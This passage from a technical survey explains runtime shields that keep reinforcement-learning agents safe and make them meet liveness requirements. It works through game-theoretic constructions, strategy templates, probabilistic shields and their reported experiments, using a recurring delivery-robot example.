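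For some requirements, no finite k is enough. Suppose a circuit must choose one of two modes at the start and keep it forever, and its first output belongs to neither. The shield has to pick a mode. If the circuit then settles on the other one, the shield must override it forever because of a single error.

If no limit k on the length of a recovery is achievable, trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never reveal it. Bloem and colleagues therefore also describe a Büchi game in which the shield must complete its recoveries again and again. If the shield can win, it has a memoryless winning strategy, which limits the length of a recovery. Under that strategy, a recovery with more steps than the game has states would repeat a state, and the environment could then prolong it forever.

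Keeping track of every possibility makes the construction exponential in the number of states of the specification automaton. The traffic light shield took a fraction of a second to build and needed only 41 logic gates and five one-bit memory cells. For rules from a widely used bus protocol, construction took 0.1 seconds for a set with 12 automaton states and 242 seconds for one with 18. It didn't finish within an hour for three of the nine sets.

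Bloem and colleagues also turned liveness requirements into safety requirements by adding deadlines. Building a shield for "p happens within 256 steps" took 33 seconds. For a more complicated requirement about the order of events, raising the deadline from 12 to 16 steps increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds.

### Learning the abstraction from experience

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main weakness of their method, but unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the state. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), Waga, Castellano and colleagues avoid needing a model in advance by learning one while the agent trains.

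Their program stores the agent's experience as a tree of action and observation sequences, then merges nodes that seem to represent the same state. This produces a finite automaton, which the program uses to build a shield. It regularly updates both as the agent gains experience. Merging lets the shield generalise. If the agent has hit a wall from one position, and the program has merged that position with another, the shield blocks the same move in both.

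The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, combines two nodes unless the merge conflicts with the data. Early in training there is little data, so RPNI could merge nodes that should stay separate, and one accident could then block harmless actions in many states. Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if a long enough sequence of steps has followed both. They also treat an action as safe in any state where the agent has never tried it, because the agent could not explore otherwise.

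A hand-made abstraction usually includes behaviour the real system can't produce, which makes the shield too cautious, while a learned one may miss behaviour the system can produce, which makes the shield too lenient. On the robot's map, a learned shield would let the robot onto the stairs until its first fall. Waga and colleagues' safety proof applies only once the learned model covers everything the system can do. They argue that this eventually happens if the agent keeps trying all allowed actions and its training episodes are long enough to reach every state.

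The method was tested on seven tasks, with 30 runs each. On every task it averaged the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour, but the size of the effect varied. In a car racing game the number fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with two robots it fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600.

The trained controllers' results also varied. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100%, but in the grid world it fell from 80% to 73%, probably because the shield also blocked useful exploration. The method increased computing time by as much as two and a half hours. It also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent's and the environment's moves are known, and Waga and colleagues modified the benchmarks to fit this assumption.

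### Computing the shield during the run

A table of allowed actions can be too large to compute in advance. In two-player Snake, the state includes the positions of both snakes' bodies, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the snakes' length. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute only the part of the table the agent will soon need.

A snake can change direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the program considers every position the opponent could reach by the time the snake arrives at the next crossing. For each direction the snake could take there, the program computes the risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

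Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in all 200 measurements. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it averaged more than ten seconds near 30 steps. In a similar setting, computing an earlier shield in advance took about six hours with a lookahead of only ten steps.

With a limited horizon, the proof that every run stays safe no longer applies. A shield that checked only the next two seconds would let the agent open the tank's valve at 95 litres, because the level can't exceed 99 in that time. The valve would then have to stay open for a third second, in which the tank could overflow. Checking three seconds ahead is enough for the tank, but in a larger system it may be hard to tell how far ahead to check. The computing time also has no fixed upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait for an answer.

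### Several agents

When several agents act at once, safety depends on the combination of their actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) first treats the whole team as a single agent. A centralised shield checks each joint action and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

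One way to shield several agents is to divide the map into regions with one shield each. A shield monitors only the agents in its region. An agent can cross a border only if one shield permits it to leave and the other permits it to join. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. Each shield is designed to account for this possibility, for example by keeping a second agent out of a cell until the first has actually left, so every combination of the shields' decisions is safe.

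In two navigation tasks with four agents, unshielded training led to about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes, while training with the divided shields led to none. The extra coordination can slow the agents down, and in the second task the unshielded agents earned higher rewards.

Larger penalties for collisions were not a good substitute for a shield. With one learning algorithm, high penalties did not prevent all collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

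ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the maps by hand and relied on a default action that is always safe. Stopping can usually serve as that action for a ground robot, but not for an aircraft. Even where stopping is safe, two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor may stay there forever without violating a requirement to avoid collisions.

### When no shield exists

If the starting state is outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee the requirement. The environment's winning strategy shows why, but it may be large and hard to read. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* describes a search for a short sequence of environment moves that leads to a violation whatever the system does.

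In the paper's example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system responds with an integer y. Two rules apply at every step:

- if x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1;
- if x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, even though each rule looks harmless. The second y must then be greater than 1 and less than 2, and there is no such integer. If y could be any real number, 1.5 would work and the requirement would be realisable.

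To find such sequences, a program writes out the requirement for k steps and uses a logic solver to check whether there are values x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ that cause a violation for all values y₀, …, yₖ₋₁. Conditions that refer to later steps count as satisfied. In the example, the solver finds no such sequence for k = 1 and finds the sequence 1, 2 for k = 2.

Some unrealisable requirements have no explanation of this kind. One example is the requirement that the light be on exactly one step before each request. No fixed sequence of requests defeats every system, since a system might happen to switch the light correctly, so the environment has to react to the light. The paper also describes a search for conditional explanations, in which the environment's moves may depend on what the system has done. This search finds an explanation whenever one exists within the chosen number of steps.

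### Limits on how fast a margin may shrink

A safety requirement can also restrict how a safety margin changes over time. Suppose the tank's margin is the distance between the current level and 99 litres, and it must never shrink by more than a fifth in one second. This is a safety property because two successive levels are enough to prove a violation. The specification automaton can check it by storing the previous level, so the shield construction stays the same.

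The new rule makes the shield more cautious. The level can rise by 2 litres in each second that the valve is open, so the margin must be at least 10 litres at the start of each such second. Opening the valve commits the agent to three of these seconds, and the margin may have shrunk by 4 litres when the third begins. The margin must therefore be at least 14 litres when the valve opens, which lowers the limit from 93 to 85 litres. To enforce a rule limiting how quickly the rate of change may vary, the automaton would have to store the last two levels. It can store any fixed number of past levels, but its size grows exponentially with that number.

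### The robot with a safety shield

For the delivery robot and the requirement "never P", the map is the abstraction, and the shield blocks only the stairs at D. The earlier learned policy that eventually falls waits with probability 0.6, takes the short way with probability 0.2, and takes the long way and the stairs with probability 0.1 each. If a preemptive shield removes the stairs and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, the robot waits with probability 2/3, takes the short way with probability 2/9, and takes the long way with probability 1/9. It never falls, and because it keeps taking the long way from time to time, it delivers infinitely often with probability 1.

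The shield is only partly responsible for the deliveries, since this policy already tended to deliver. If a policy always chooses the stairs, a post-posed shield has to replace that action, and Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action as the replacement. The robot delivers on every trip if the designer picks the long way but stays at the depot forever if the designer picks waiting, even though both shields are correct and block the same action.

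If a policy always waits, the shield never replaces its action. Each wait leads from D back to D, which is in the winning region, so the robot can wait forever.

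## Shields that also enforce liveness

A shield that makes the waiting robot deliver must eventually override a wait, although no particular wait is a mistake. A fixed list of allowed actions was enough for a safety requirement, because the robot could combine them in any order and still win. No such list captures every way of winning a liveness game, so a shield for liveness has to exclude some winning strategies. Existing methods differ mainly in which ones they exclude.

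### Why no strategy allows every way of winning

For every k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the strategy "after each return to D, wait k times, then take the long way" wins, even against an adversary. No single strategy can allow everything these strategies do and still win, even if it can allow several actions at once. After any number n of waits, it would have to allow another, because the strategy with k = n + 1 waits at that point. The robot could therefore wait forever, and the strategy would lose.

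Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, prove that a parity game has a most permissive winning strategy only if every infinite path that stays in the winning region wins, which makes it essentially a safety game. In any other parity game, some infinite path stays in the region but loses, such as endless waiting at D. For each finite beginning of this path, there is a strategy that follows it that far and then switches to a winning strategy. This strategy wins, because the play is still in the winning region at the switch and a parity condition doesn't depend on any finite beginning. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all of these behaviours, so it would allow every finite beginning of the losing path, and therefore the path itself. When every path that stays in the region wins, the most permissive strategy is to stay there.

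The proof relies on describing a strategy by the actions it allows after each history, so a run is allowed if every step in it is allowed. The formula □◇G doesn't have this problem, because it describes exactly the runs in which the robot delivers infinitely often, but it doesn't specify the robot's next action.

### Bounding the delay

Bernet and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every behaviour of every *memoryless* winning strategy, and they prove that a permissive winning strategy with finite memory always exists. They wanted such strategies because a controller with several options can carry on when one action is temporarily unavailable, and because an engineer can later refine the controller without starting again.

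Their construction turns the parity game into a safety game by limiting delays. It keeps one counter for each odd colour, as in small progress measures, and caps each counter at the number of states with that colour. A visit to an odd colour adds one to its counter. If that counter is full, the increment carries to the next higher counter. A visit to any colour also resets the counters for lower colours. The system loses the safety game if the highest counter overflows.

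A memoryless winning strategy never causes an overflow. An overflow would require the play to contain a loop whose highest colour is odd, and the environment could repeat that loop forever against a memoryless strategy and win.

The robot needs one counter, because 1 is the only odd colour. Five states have colour 1, so the cap is 5. The counter rises by one whenever the robot leaves one of these states and returns to zero when it leaves G. Working backwards from G, the robot can arrive at L with a counter of at most 4, at D with at most 3 and at C with at most 2. It can't afford the stairs at all. At D, this gives the following rule:

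| Counter on arrival at D | Allowed actions |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | wait, short way, long way |
| 2 | wait, long way |
| 3 | long way |

The robot may wait up to three times before a delivery or make one failed attempt at the corridor. A shield could enforce this rule like any other safety requirement.

Permissiveness requires less than this. The robot's only memoryless winning strategy is to always take the long way, and that strategy is already permissive. The waits and the attempt at the corridor are a by-product of the cap, which has little to do with the task. If the designer first deleted the stairs and the pit, which the robot must never enter anyway, only three states of colour 1 would remain. The robot could then wait once but could not try the corridor. Raising the cap allows more winning strategies, but any cap excludes some.

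The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original, since it has a copy of each state for every setting of the counters. But a lower setting is never worse for the system, so a program only has to store the highest safe setting for each state. The resulting algorithm is Jurdziński's small progress measures, in the form with counters for the odd colours. For n states and d colours, it takes O(n^(d/2+1)) time.

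### Strategy templates

Another approach leaves the length of each delay open and restricts what may go on forever. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, define a strategy template by three kinds of condition on the system's edges:

| Part of the template | Condition on a run | In LTL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a set U of unsafe edges | it never takes an edge e in U | □¬e |
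| a set F of "co-live" edges | it takes each edge e in F only finitely often | ◇□¬e |
| a list of live groups H | if the source states of H recur, so do the edges of H | □◇source(H) → □◇H |

A strategy follows the template if all its runs satisfy these conditions. The template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every state in the winning region.

For a Büchi game, a program first computes the winning region and marks every system edge that leaves it as unsafe. For the robot, this is the edge from D to S. The program then works backwards from the target. In each round it adds the states from which both players are forced into the current set, followed by the system states that have an edge into it. Those edges form a live group. Starting from G, the program adds L, whose only exit is G, and then D, which has an edge to L. Both exits of C now lead into the set, so C joins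 too, and the robot has no further choices to restrict. Its template is

- never take the stairs;
- if D recurs, take the long way infinitely often.

A robot follows this template even if it waits a million times before each delivery, or waits longer before each trip than before the last, but it violates the template if it waits forever.

If someone repairs the loose step, and the robot must keep delivering but eventually stop using the stairs, the template includes a co-live edge for the stairs. The robot can then use them any finite number of times, which a list of allowed edges couldn't express.

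Templates still exclude some winning strategies. A robot that tries the corridor first and takes the long way only after being pushed back delivers within five moves of leaving D, wherever the environment sends it. But if the corridor is always clear, the robot never takes the long way, so it violates the template even though it keeps delivering forever. Anand and colleagues give a similar example with a strategy that chooses moves based on the last few states. If the designer treats the corridor as random instead of adversarial, it is enough to use a more permissive group, which requires the robot to take either the short way or the long way infinitely often. The robot then wins almost surely.

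Computing a template takes the same worst-case time as solving the game with the usual algorithms. For n states and m edges, this is O(m) for safety, O(nm) for a Büchi condition and n^(d+O(1)) for a parity condition with highest colour d. A program can then easily extract a single strategy by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and cycling through all remaining edges at each state. For the robot, this means waiting, taking the short way and taking the long way in turn. This works because the algorithms always produce templates without conflicts, so every state keeps at least one usable edge, and every source state of a group keeps a usable edge from that group.

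### Adding requirements and losing actions

A program can combine several requirements by computing a template for each and imposing all their conditions together. If the conditions conflict at some states, the program requires the play to visit those states only finitely often and recomputes the templates.

This can fail even if a solution exists. Suppose one requirement is "keep delivering, or eventually park at the depot", with colour 0 for D, 2 for G and 1 elsewhere. The algorithm finds that the robot can force deliveries and requires it to take the long way infinitely often. A second requirement, "eventually stop delivering", makes the long way co-live. The two conditions conflict at D, and since the robot can't avoid D forever, the algorithm reports that the robot can't win from anywhere. Yet waiting at D forever satisfies both requirements. The first template omitted this option because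 it recorded only one of the two ways to win.

In tests by Anand and colleagues on more than 1,400 games, however, their tool PeSTel always found the complete winning region when it finished. The games came from the SYNTCOMP benchmarks, mostly with randomly generated requirements added. When the requirements arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average and an established complete algorithm took 208, because that algorithm had to start again after each addition. When all requirements were known at the start, PeSTel was slower on the same games, averaging 60 milliseconds against 47, so its advantage is in updating an existing solution.

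A template can also show whether the system can manage without an action that has stopped working. The program marks the action as unsafe and checks for conflicts. If the long way closes, the robot's only live group has no usable edge left, which is a conflict. Solving the game again shows that an adversary now wins. If the corridor is random, the live group is larger and still contains the short way, so the template still works. In tests on over 200 games with randomly chosen faulty edges, most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges were faulty.

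### From a template to a shield

A template restricts infinite runs, but a shield has to act at each step. Anand and colleagues (2025) use counters to apply the template step by step. Their shields, STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), correct an already trained policy that outputs a probability for each action.

For each co-live edge, the shield counts how often the robot has taken it. For each live group, it counts visits to the group's source states since the robot last took an edge of the group. Let μ(a) be the policy's probability for action a. The shield gives each action a score:

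| Action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| unsafe | 0 |
| co-live, taken c times so far | μ(a) − γc |
| in a live group with counter c | μ(a) + γc |
| any other | μ(a) |

The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales the remaining probabilities.

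Take the robot's learned policy again. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05, and suppose the robot has visited D three times without taking the long way:

| | Wait | Short way | Long way | Stairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| policy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 · 3 = 0.4 | 0 |
| divided by their sum, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |

No remaining action is below the threshold, so the last row is the final distribution. If the robot now takes the long way, the counter returns to zero. Otherwise it rises to four, and the probability of the long way rises to 0.38 at the next visit.

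With this setting, the robot takes the long way on about every fourth visit to D, compared with every ninth if a shield only removed the stairs. A delivery through the corridor doesn't reset the counter, because the template requires the robot to take the long way. The shield therefore sometimes sends the robot the long way even when the corridor is working well.

The threshold makes the guarantee hold surely. Suppose a policy always waits. After c waits, its probability of waiting again is 1/(1 + 0.1c), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Without a threshold, the robot would deliver almost surely, but the run in which it waits forever would remain possible. With θ = 0.05, waiting is no longer an option after 190 waits. The robot will usually leave much sooner, since the probability that it waits more than four times is about 0.42.

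At any fixed setting, this shield also enforces a bounded delay, as the construction of Bernet and colleagues does. The bound depends on two parameters that the operator can change, rather than on the number of states. Anand and colleagues suggest raising γ when a robot's battery is low, so that the robot goes to the charger soon, and lowering γ when there is no hurry.

Co-live edges, by contrast, lose score as they are used. If the stairs are repaired but the robot must eventually stop using them, then with γ = 0.1 a single use lowers their score from 0.1 to 0. With γ = 0.001, the robot can use them up to a hundred times.

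### When the shield is correct

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template for every γ above zero. Runs that start in the winning region therefore satisfy the specification, surely or almost surely depending on the kind of template the designer computed.

The theorem assumes that the policy gives every available action a positive probability. Otherwise, a policy might put all its probability on the stairs, and no probability would be left to scale after the shield removed them. Adding a tiny probability to every action first prevents this. The threshold must also be low enough that the shield leaves at least one action.

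The proof assumes that γ stays fixed during a run. If an operator kept lowering γ fast enough, the product γc would shrink even as the counter grew, and the robot could wait forever. A positive lower limit on γ prevents this.

A new requirement can also arrive during the run. The shield then switches to a combined template, and the guarantee still holds if the robot is in the winning region for all the requirements together when the new one arrives. If the robot has already entered the pit when someone asks for deliveries, for example, no shield can guarantee them.

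### How much reward the shield costs

A shield could satisfy a liveness requirement by ignoring the policy. Anand and colleagues therefore also prove bounds on how much their shield changes the policy's behavior. For any length l and any ε > 0, γ and θ can be set so that every history of length l that can still continue to a satisfying run is at most ε less likely with the shield than without it.

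The bounds on reward need stronger conditions:

| Reward | Conditions for staying within ε of the original policy |
| --- | --- |
| discounted | the winning region contains every state |
| long-run average, Büchi condition | also, every state can reach every other |
| long-run average, parity condition | also, from every odd-coloured state the system can force a visit to a higher even colour |

The discounted case follows from the bound on histories, because rewards far in the future add little to the total. A small γ leaves the early part of the run almost unchanged and delays most of the intervention until it no longer matters for the reward.

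The robot's full map fails the first condition because S and P lie outside the winning region. If the original policy earned its reward on the stairs, no shield could preserve that reward. The designer can instead train the policy with a safety shield that keeps the robot off the stairs, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' method. The remaining map of D, C, L and G meets all the conditions.

With an average-reward objective, a near-optimal robot may deliver very rarely. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each wait and nothing for any other move. The best policy always waits and earns an average of 1. With γ = 0.1, the shielded robot waits about 4.3 times between trips. Each trip takes three moves, so the robot averages about 0.59 and delivers about every seven steps. With γ = 0.0001 and a threshold low enough not to matter, it waits about 126 times between trips, so it averages about 0.98 but delivers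 only about once every 129 steps. Both robots meet the requirement to deliver infinitely often, which sets no minimum frequency.

A smaller γ requires a smaller threshold θ. The threshold applies to every action, including those in a live group, so with γ = 0.0001 and θ = 0.05 the shield would block the long way for the first 526 waits.

### What the shield adds to a random policy

Anand and colleagues point out that, under the conditions for the average-reward results, any policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability meets the requirement almost surely, because it keeps visiting every state, including those with the highest colour. Removing the stairs was enough to ensure that the learned robot policy would keep making deliveries forever with probability 1.

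In these models, the shield mainly increases how often the robot delivers, and it can also replace an almost-sure guarantee with a sure one. If the corridor is modelled as a fair coin, the learned policy without the stairs delivers once every seven steps on average, and the shield with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05 raises this to about once every five. The same shield helps far more with a policy that waits with probability 0.998 and takes the short and long ways with probability 0.001 each, raising its delivery rate from about once every 670 steps to about once every seven.

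Anand and colleagues also state a theorem that suitable parameters achieve any chosen visiting frequency up to 1. The theorem can't be correct as printed, because the robot needs three moves for each delivery and so can't be at G more than a third of the time. The bound on the counters does imply some minimum frequency, but that minimum depends on the map.

### The experiments with STARs

For their main experiment, Anand and colleagues generated 383 square grids, with sides of 5 to 13 cells and randomly placed walls. Each grid had a region with positive rewards and another that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. A policy trained only for average reward then ran for 100,000 steps from a random starting cell, once with the STARs shield and once with a simple alternative that randomly perturbed the policy's choices.

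Both methods could keep the average reward near its maximum, but at similar rewards the shielded robot visited the required region much more often. Random perturbation makes a robot wander over the whole grid until it happens to reach the region, while the template sends it there directly. The perturbed robots also never visited the region often, no matter how much reward they gave up. Raising γ increased the number of visits and lowered the reward, more steeply when the regions were far apart.

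The result supports using templates over undirected randomness, which is a weak baseline. There was no comparison with other shields because the tools for the two closest methods were not accessible. The grids are also small enough to solve completely, so they don't test whether the method works on large maps.

A second demonstration used Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a policy controls a spacecraft's engines. The original policy landed safely but not always on the marked pad, and the shield guided it to the pad. A safety shield can prevent a crash but can't make the craft land on the pad. Anand and colleagues present this case through recordings rather than success rates.

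Lunar Lander has continuous positions, so the paper computes the template on a grid. The proof carries over only if the grid includes every transition that can occur and the craft can make any progress guaranteed on the grid. The paper leaves constructing such abstractions to future work.

### Putting a price on interference

*Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) had already combined a learned controller with a liveness requirement. In a quantitative game, each step has a numerical penalty, and the players compete over a quantity such as the long-run average penalty. The shield incurs a penalty when it changes the controller's choice, so a good shield meets its requirement with a low average penalty.

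According to Anand and colleagues, this shield has a fixed enforcement parameter and doesn't use a policy's probabilities. It also can't adapt to a new requirement or a changed map during a run. For STARs, the size of an intervention is the distance between the shielded distribution and the original one. If the template contains only live groups, suitable settings make the expected average distance as small as desired. No experiment has compared the two methods, so it's unclear which gives better results on a task that both can handle.

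Minimising the average cost can make the events that liveness requires increasingly rare. Suppose the policy always waits, and each change to its choice costs 1. A shield could send the robot on a delivery after 1 wait, then after 2 more, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. The robot would deliver infinitely often, but the average cost and the frequency of deliveries would both fall to zero. A deterministic shield with finite memory can't do this. If it let more waits pass than it has memory states, it would return to an earlier memory state and never intervene again. Its average cost is therefore positive, and a shield with more memory can always do better. So "interfere as little as possible" doesn't single out a best shield unless the designer also limits the memory or sets a minimum frequency of deliveries.

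A related way to compare strategies is to penalize them for the options they remove. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) measure this penalty as the average number or weight of blocked transitions. They translate the problem into games that combine a parity condition with a long-run average to show that deciding how permissive a winning strategy can be is in both NP and coNP, the same upper bound as for deciding who wins a parity game.

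### Repairing a shield when its assumptions fail

All these shields depend on a model of the environment and may fail when the environment deviates from it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the specification during the run.

Their shield starts from a GR(1) specification, which states the environment assumptions explicitly. It blocks any action that would break a safety rule or leave the winning region of the GR(1) game. The agent therefore always has a strategy that can still meet the liveness requirements, but Georgescu and colleagues note that the shield doesn't make the agent follow one. The shield would let the robot wait at D forever.

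What it adds is a repair procedure. A monitor checks each step against the assumptions. If one fails, the agent pauses and a program proceeds as follows:

```
repair(assumptions, guarantees, observed run):
    weaken the assumptions until they permit the observed run
    while the system can't meet the guarantees:
        compute a winning strategy for the environment
        use it to weaken the guarantees
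    build a new shield
```

The program finds the weaker rules with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realisable and permits the observed run. The repair can only weaken the assumptions and guarantees.

One test concerns a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules. The repaired specification requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Dropping the methane rule would also resolve the contradiction, so the choice reflects a judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

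The mine also has a liveness requirement that high water is always eventually cleared. This is unrealisable if methane can stay forever, so the designers add the assumption that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. Two steps are enough time to pump the water down. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so it never leads the monitor to trigger a repair. The monitor can only warn that no such interval has occurred for a long time.

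The agents trained in a simulation in which the original assumption held, and Georgescu and colleagues then tested them in one where it failed. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs, and the last column shows how often the agents met the repaired safety rules:

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
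| learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| learned policy, fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| learned policy, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

A learned policy can be worth keeping because it can pump when electricity is cheap, whereas the fixed controller follows the rules but does not account for the price. The adaptive shield kept most of this advantage and changed the policy's action in 19% of steps.

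The second test used Seaquest, the submarine game from the early shielding experiments. Once oxygen fell to a certain level, it began to run out twice as fast. A fixed shield based on the original rate never kept the submarine supplied, while the adaptive shield always did. The adaptive shield's average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that used the correct rate from the start. With only five training runs each, this difference could be due to chance.

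The repair in Seaquest made the specification realisable again by removing part of the liveness specification, namely two requirements to keep rescuing divers at certain depths. It kept the oxygen rule. The 100% success rate counts only that rule, because the shield can't enforce the rescues. A standard method that trains policies under constraints, without a shield, also reached 100%, but its policies were so cautious that they scored only 20.

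## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

The safety shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every action after which it could no longer rule out a violation, however unlikely. This can leave an agent with almost no permitted actions. If every route out of the depot carries a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the pit, waiting is the only action without risk, so the shield allows nothing else and the robot never delivers. A designer who accepts a total risk of 0.1 could let the robot make about 105,000 trips.

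A shield that accepts some risk needs the probabilities of the possible outcomes as well as the map. The designer must also choose how to spread the permitted risk over the run, and that choice causes most of the difficulties described below.

### Limiting the risk of each step

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the δ-shield. For each action a, a model checker computes v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let v* be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a if

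δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all actions do. With δ = 0.5, an action passes if its risk is at most twice that of the safest action. The safest action passes at any δ, so the agent always has a move. An operator can change δ during the run because the shield only compares stored numbers. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily if the agent stops making progress.

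The shield was tested on Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. A program first learned how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The model checker Storm then computed the risk that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the next ten steps. The horizon was limited because over an unlimited one this risk is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, and errors in the learned model add up. The dots that Pac-Man collects affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out of the model reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹².

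The results below are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield always raised the score, but it rarely led to a win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. Another possible reason is that their program computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. If there is a ghost at each end of a corridor, both separate risks are low because Pac-Man could escape from either ghost alone, but he can't escape from both.

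In a second test, a forklift had to fetch packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the total

The value v(a) is computed on the assumption that the agent makes the safest choices from then on. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability.

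On the robot's original map, the stairs drop it into the pit with probability 0.1, and the other actions at D carry no risk. So v* is 0, and the formula blocks the stairs for every δ above zero. Wherever a risk-free action exists, this δ-shield is no more permissive than a classical one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests an additive version, which allows a if v(a) ≤ v* + δ. With δ = 0.1 it allows the stairs, because a robot that takes them once and then the long way every time after that falls with probability 0.1.

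The values are the same at the next visit to D, so the shield allows the stairs again. A robot that always takes the stairs has probably fallen by its seventh trip, and it eventually falls with probability 1.

The multiplicative version has the same fault if some risk is unavoidable. Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps, each with a 0.1 chance of failure. The agent can avoid the first two risks but not the third, so the lowest possible total risk is 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows each avoidable risk because taking just one raises the total only to 0.19. An agent that takes both avoidable risks fails with probability 0.271.

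One remedy is to judge each action by the worst choices that could follow it instead of the best. Jansen and colleagues considered this but warned that it may leave the agent with no allowed action. This would happen to the robot at D, because after any action there it could still take the stairs on every later trip.

A risk budget of 0.1 for the whole run lets the robot take the stairs only once, because a second trip would raise the risk to 0.19. To enforce this budget, the shield has to store whether the robot has already taken the stairs. Classical shields and δ-shields, by contrast, use only the current state.

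### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

At a threshold of zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and never changes one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield does both.

Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to a left or a right room. In each room the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that always fails, and the designer accepts a failure probability of 0.5:

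| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

The first three policies are safe, so a fully permissive shield must leave them unchanged. The second policy takes the risky action in the left room and the third takes it in the right room, so the shield has to allow it in both. But then it also allows the fourth policy, which always fails.

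The agent enters only one room per run, and a shield that receives only the history and the current choice has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. This problem doesn't arise when the threshold is zero, because a policy with zero risk can't take any risk in either room.

### Assumptions about the paths not taken

Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that rely on an assumption about the other paths. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy makes the safest choices on those paths. At each decision, the shield calculates how much the policy's choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplies this by the probability of reaching that decision, and adds the result to a running total. It allows risky choices until the total would exceed the budget.

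This shield never blocks a safe policy, and it correctly stops a robot that always takes the stairs, because the first trip uses up the budget of 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. But it fails to stop a robot that tosses a fair coin at each visit to D to choose between the stairs and the long way. The first toss adds 0.05. The robot reaches the second toss by any particular path with probability at most 1/2, so that toss adds at most 0.025, the third at most 0.0125, and so on. The total never reaches 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, although the robot eventually falls with probability 1.

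The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous choices on the other paths. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could cause and subtracts however much the agent's own choices have reduced it. It allows risky choices only once the result is at or below the threshold. Every policy is therefore safe, but the shield can be very restrictive. No matter how many careful trips the robot has made, it could still take the stairs on every future trip, so the worst-case risk stays at 1 and the shield never allows the stairs. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical one.

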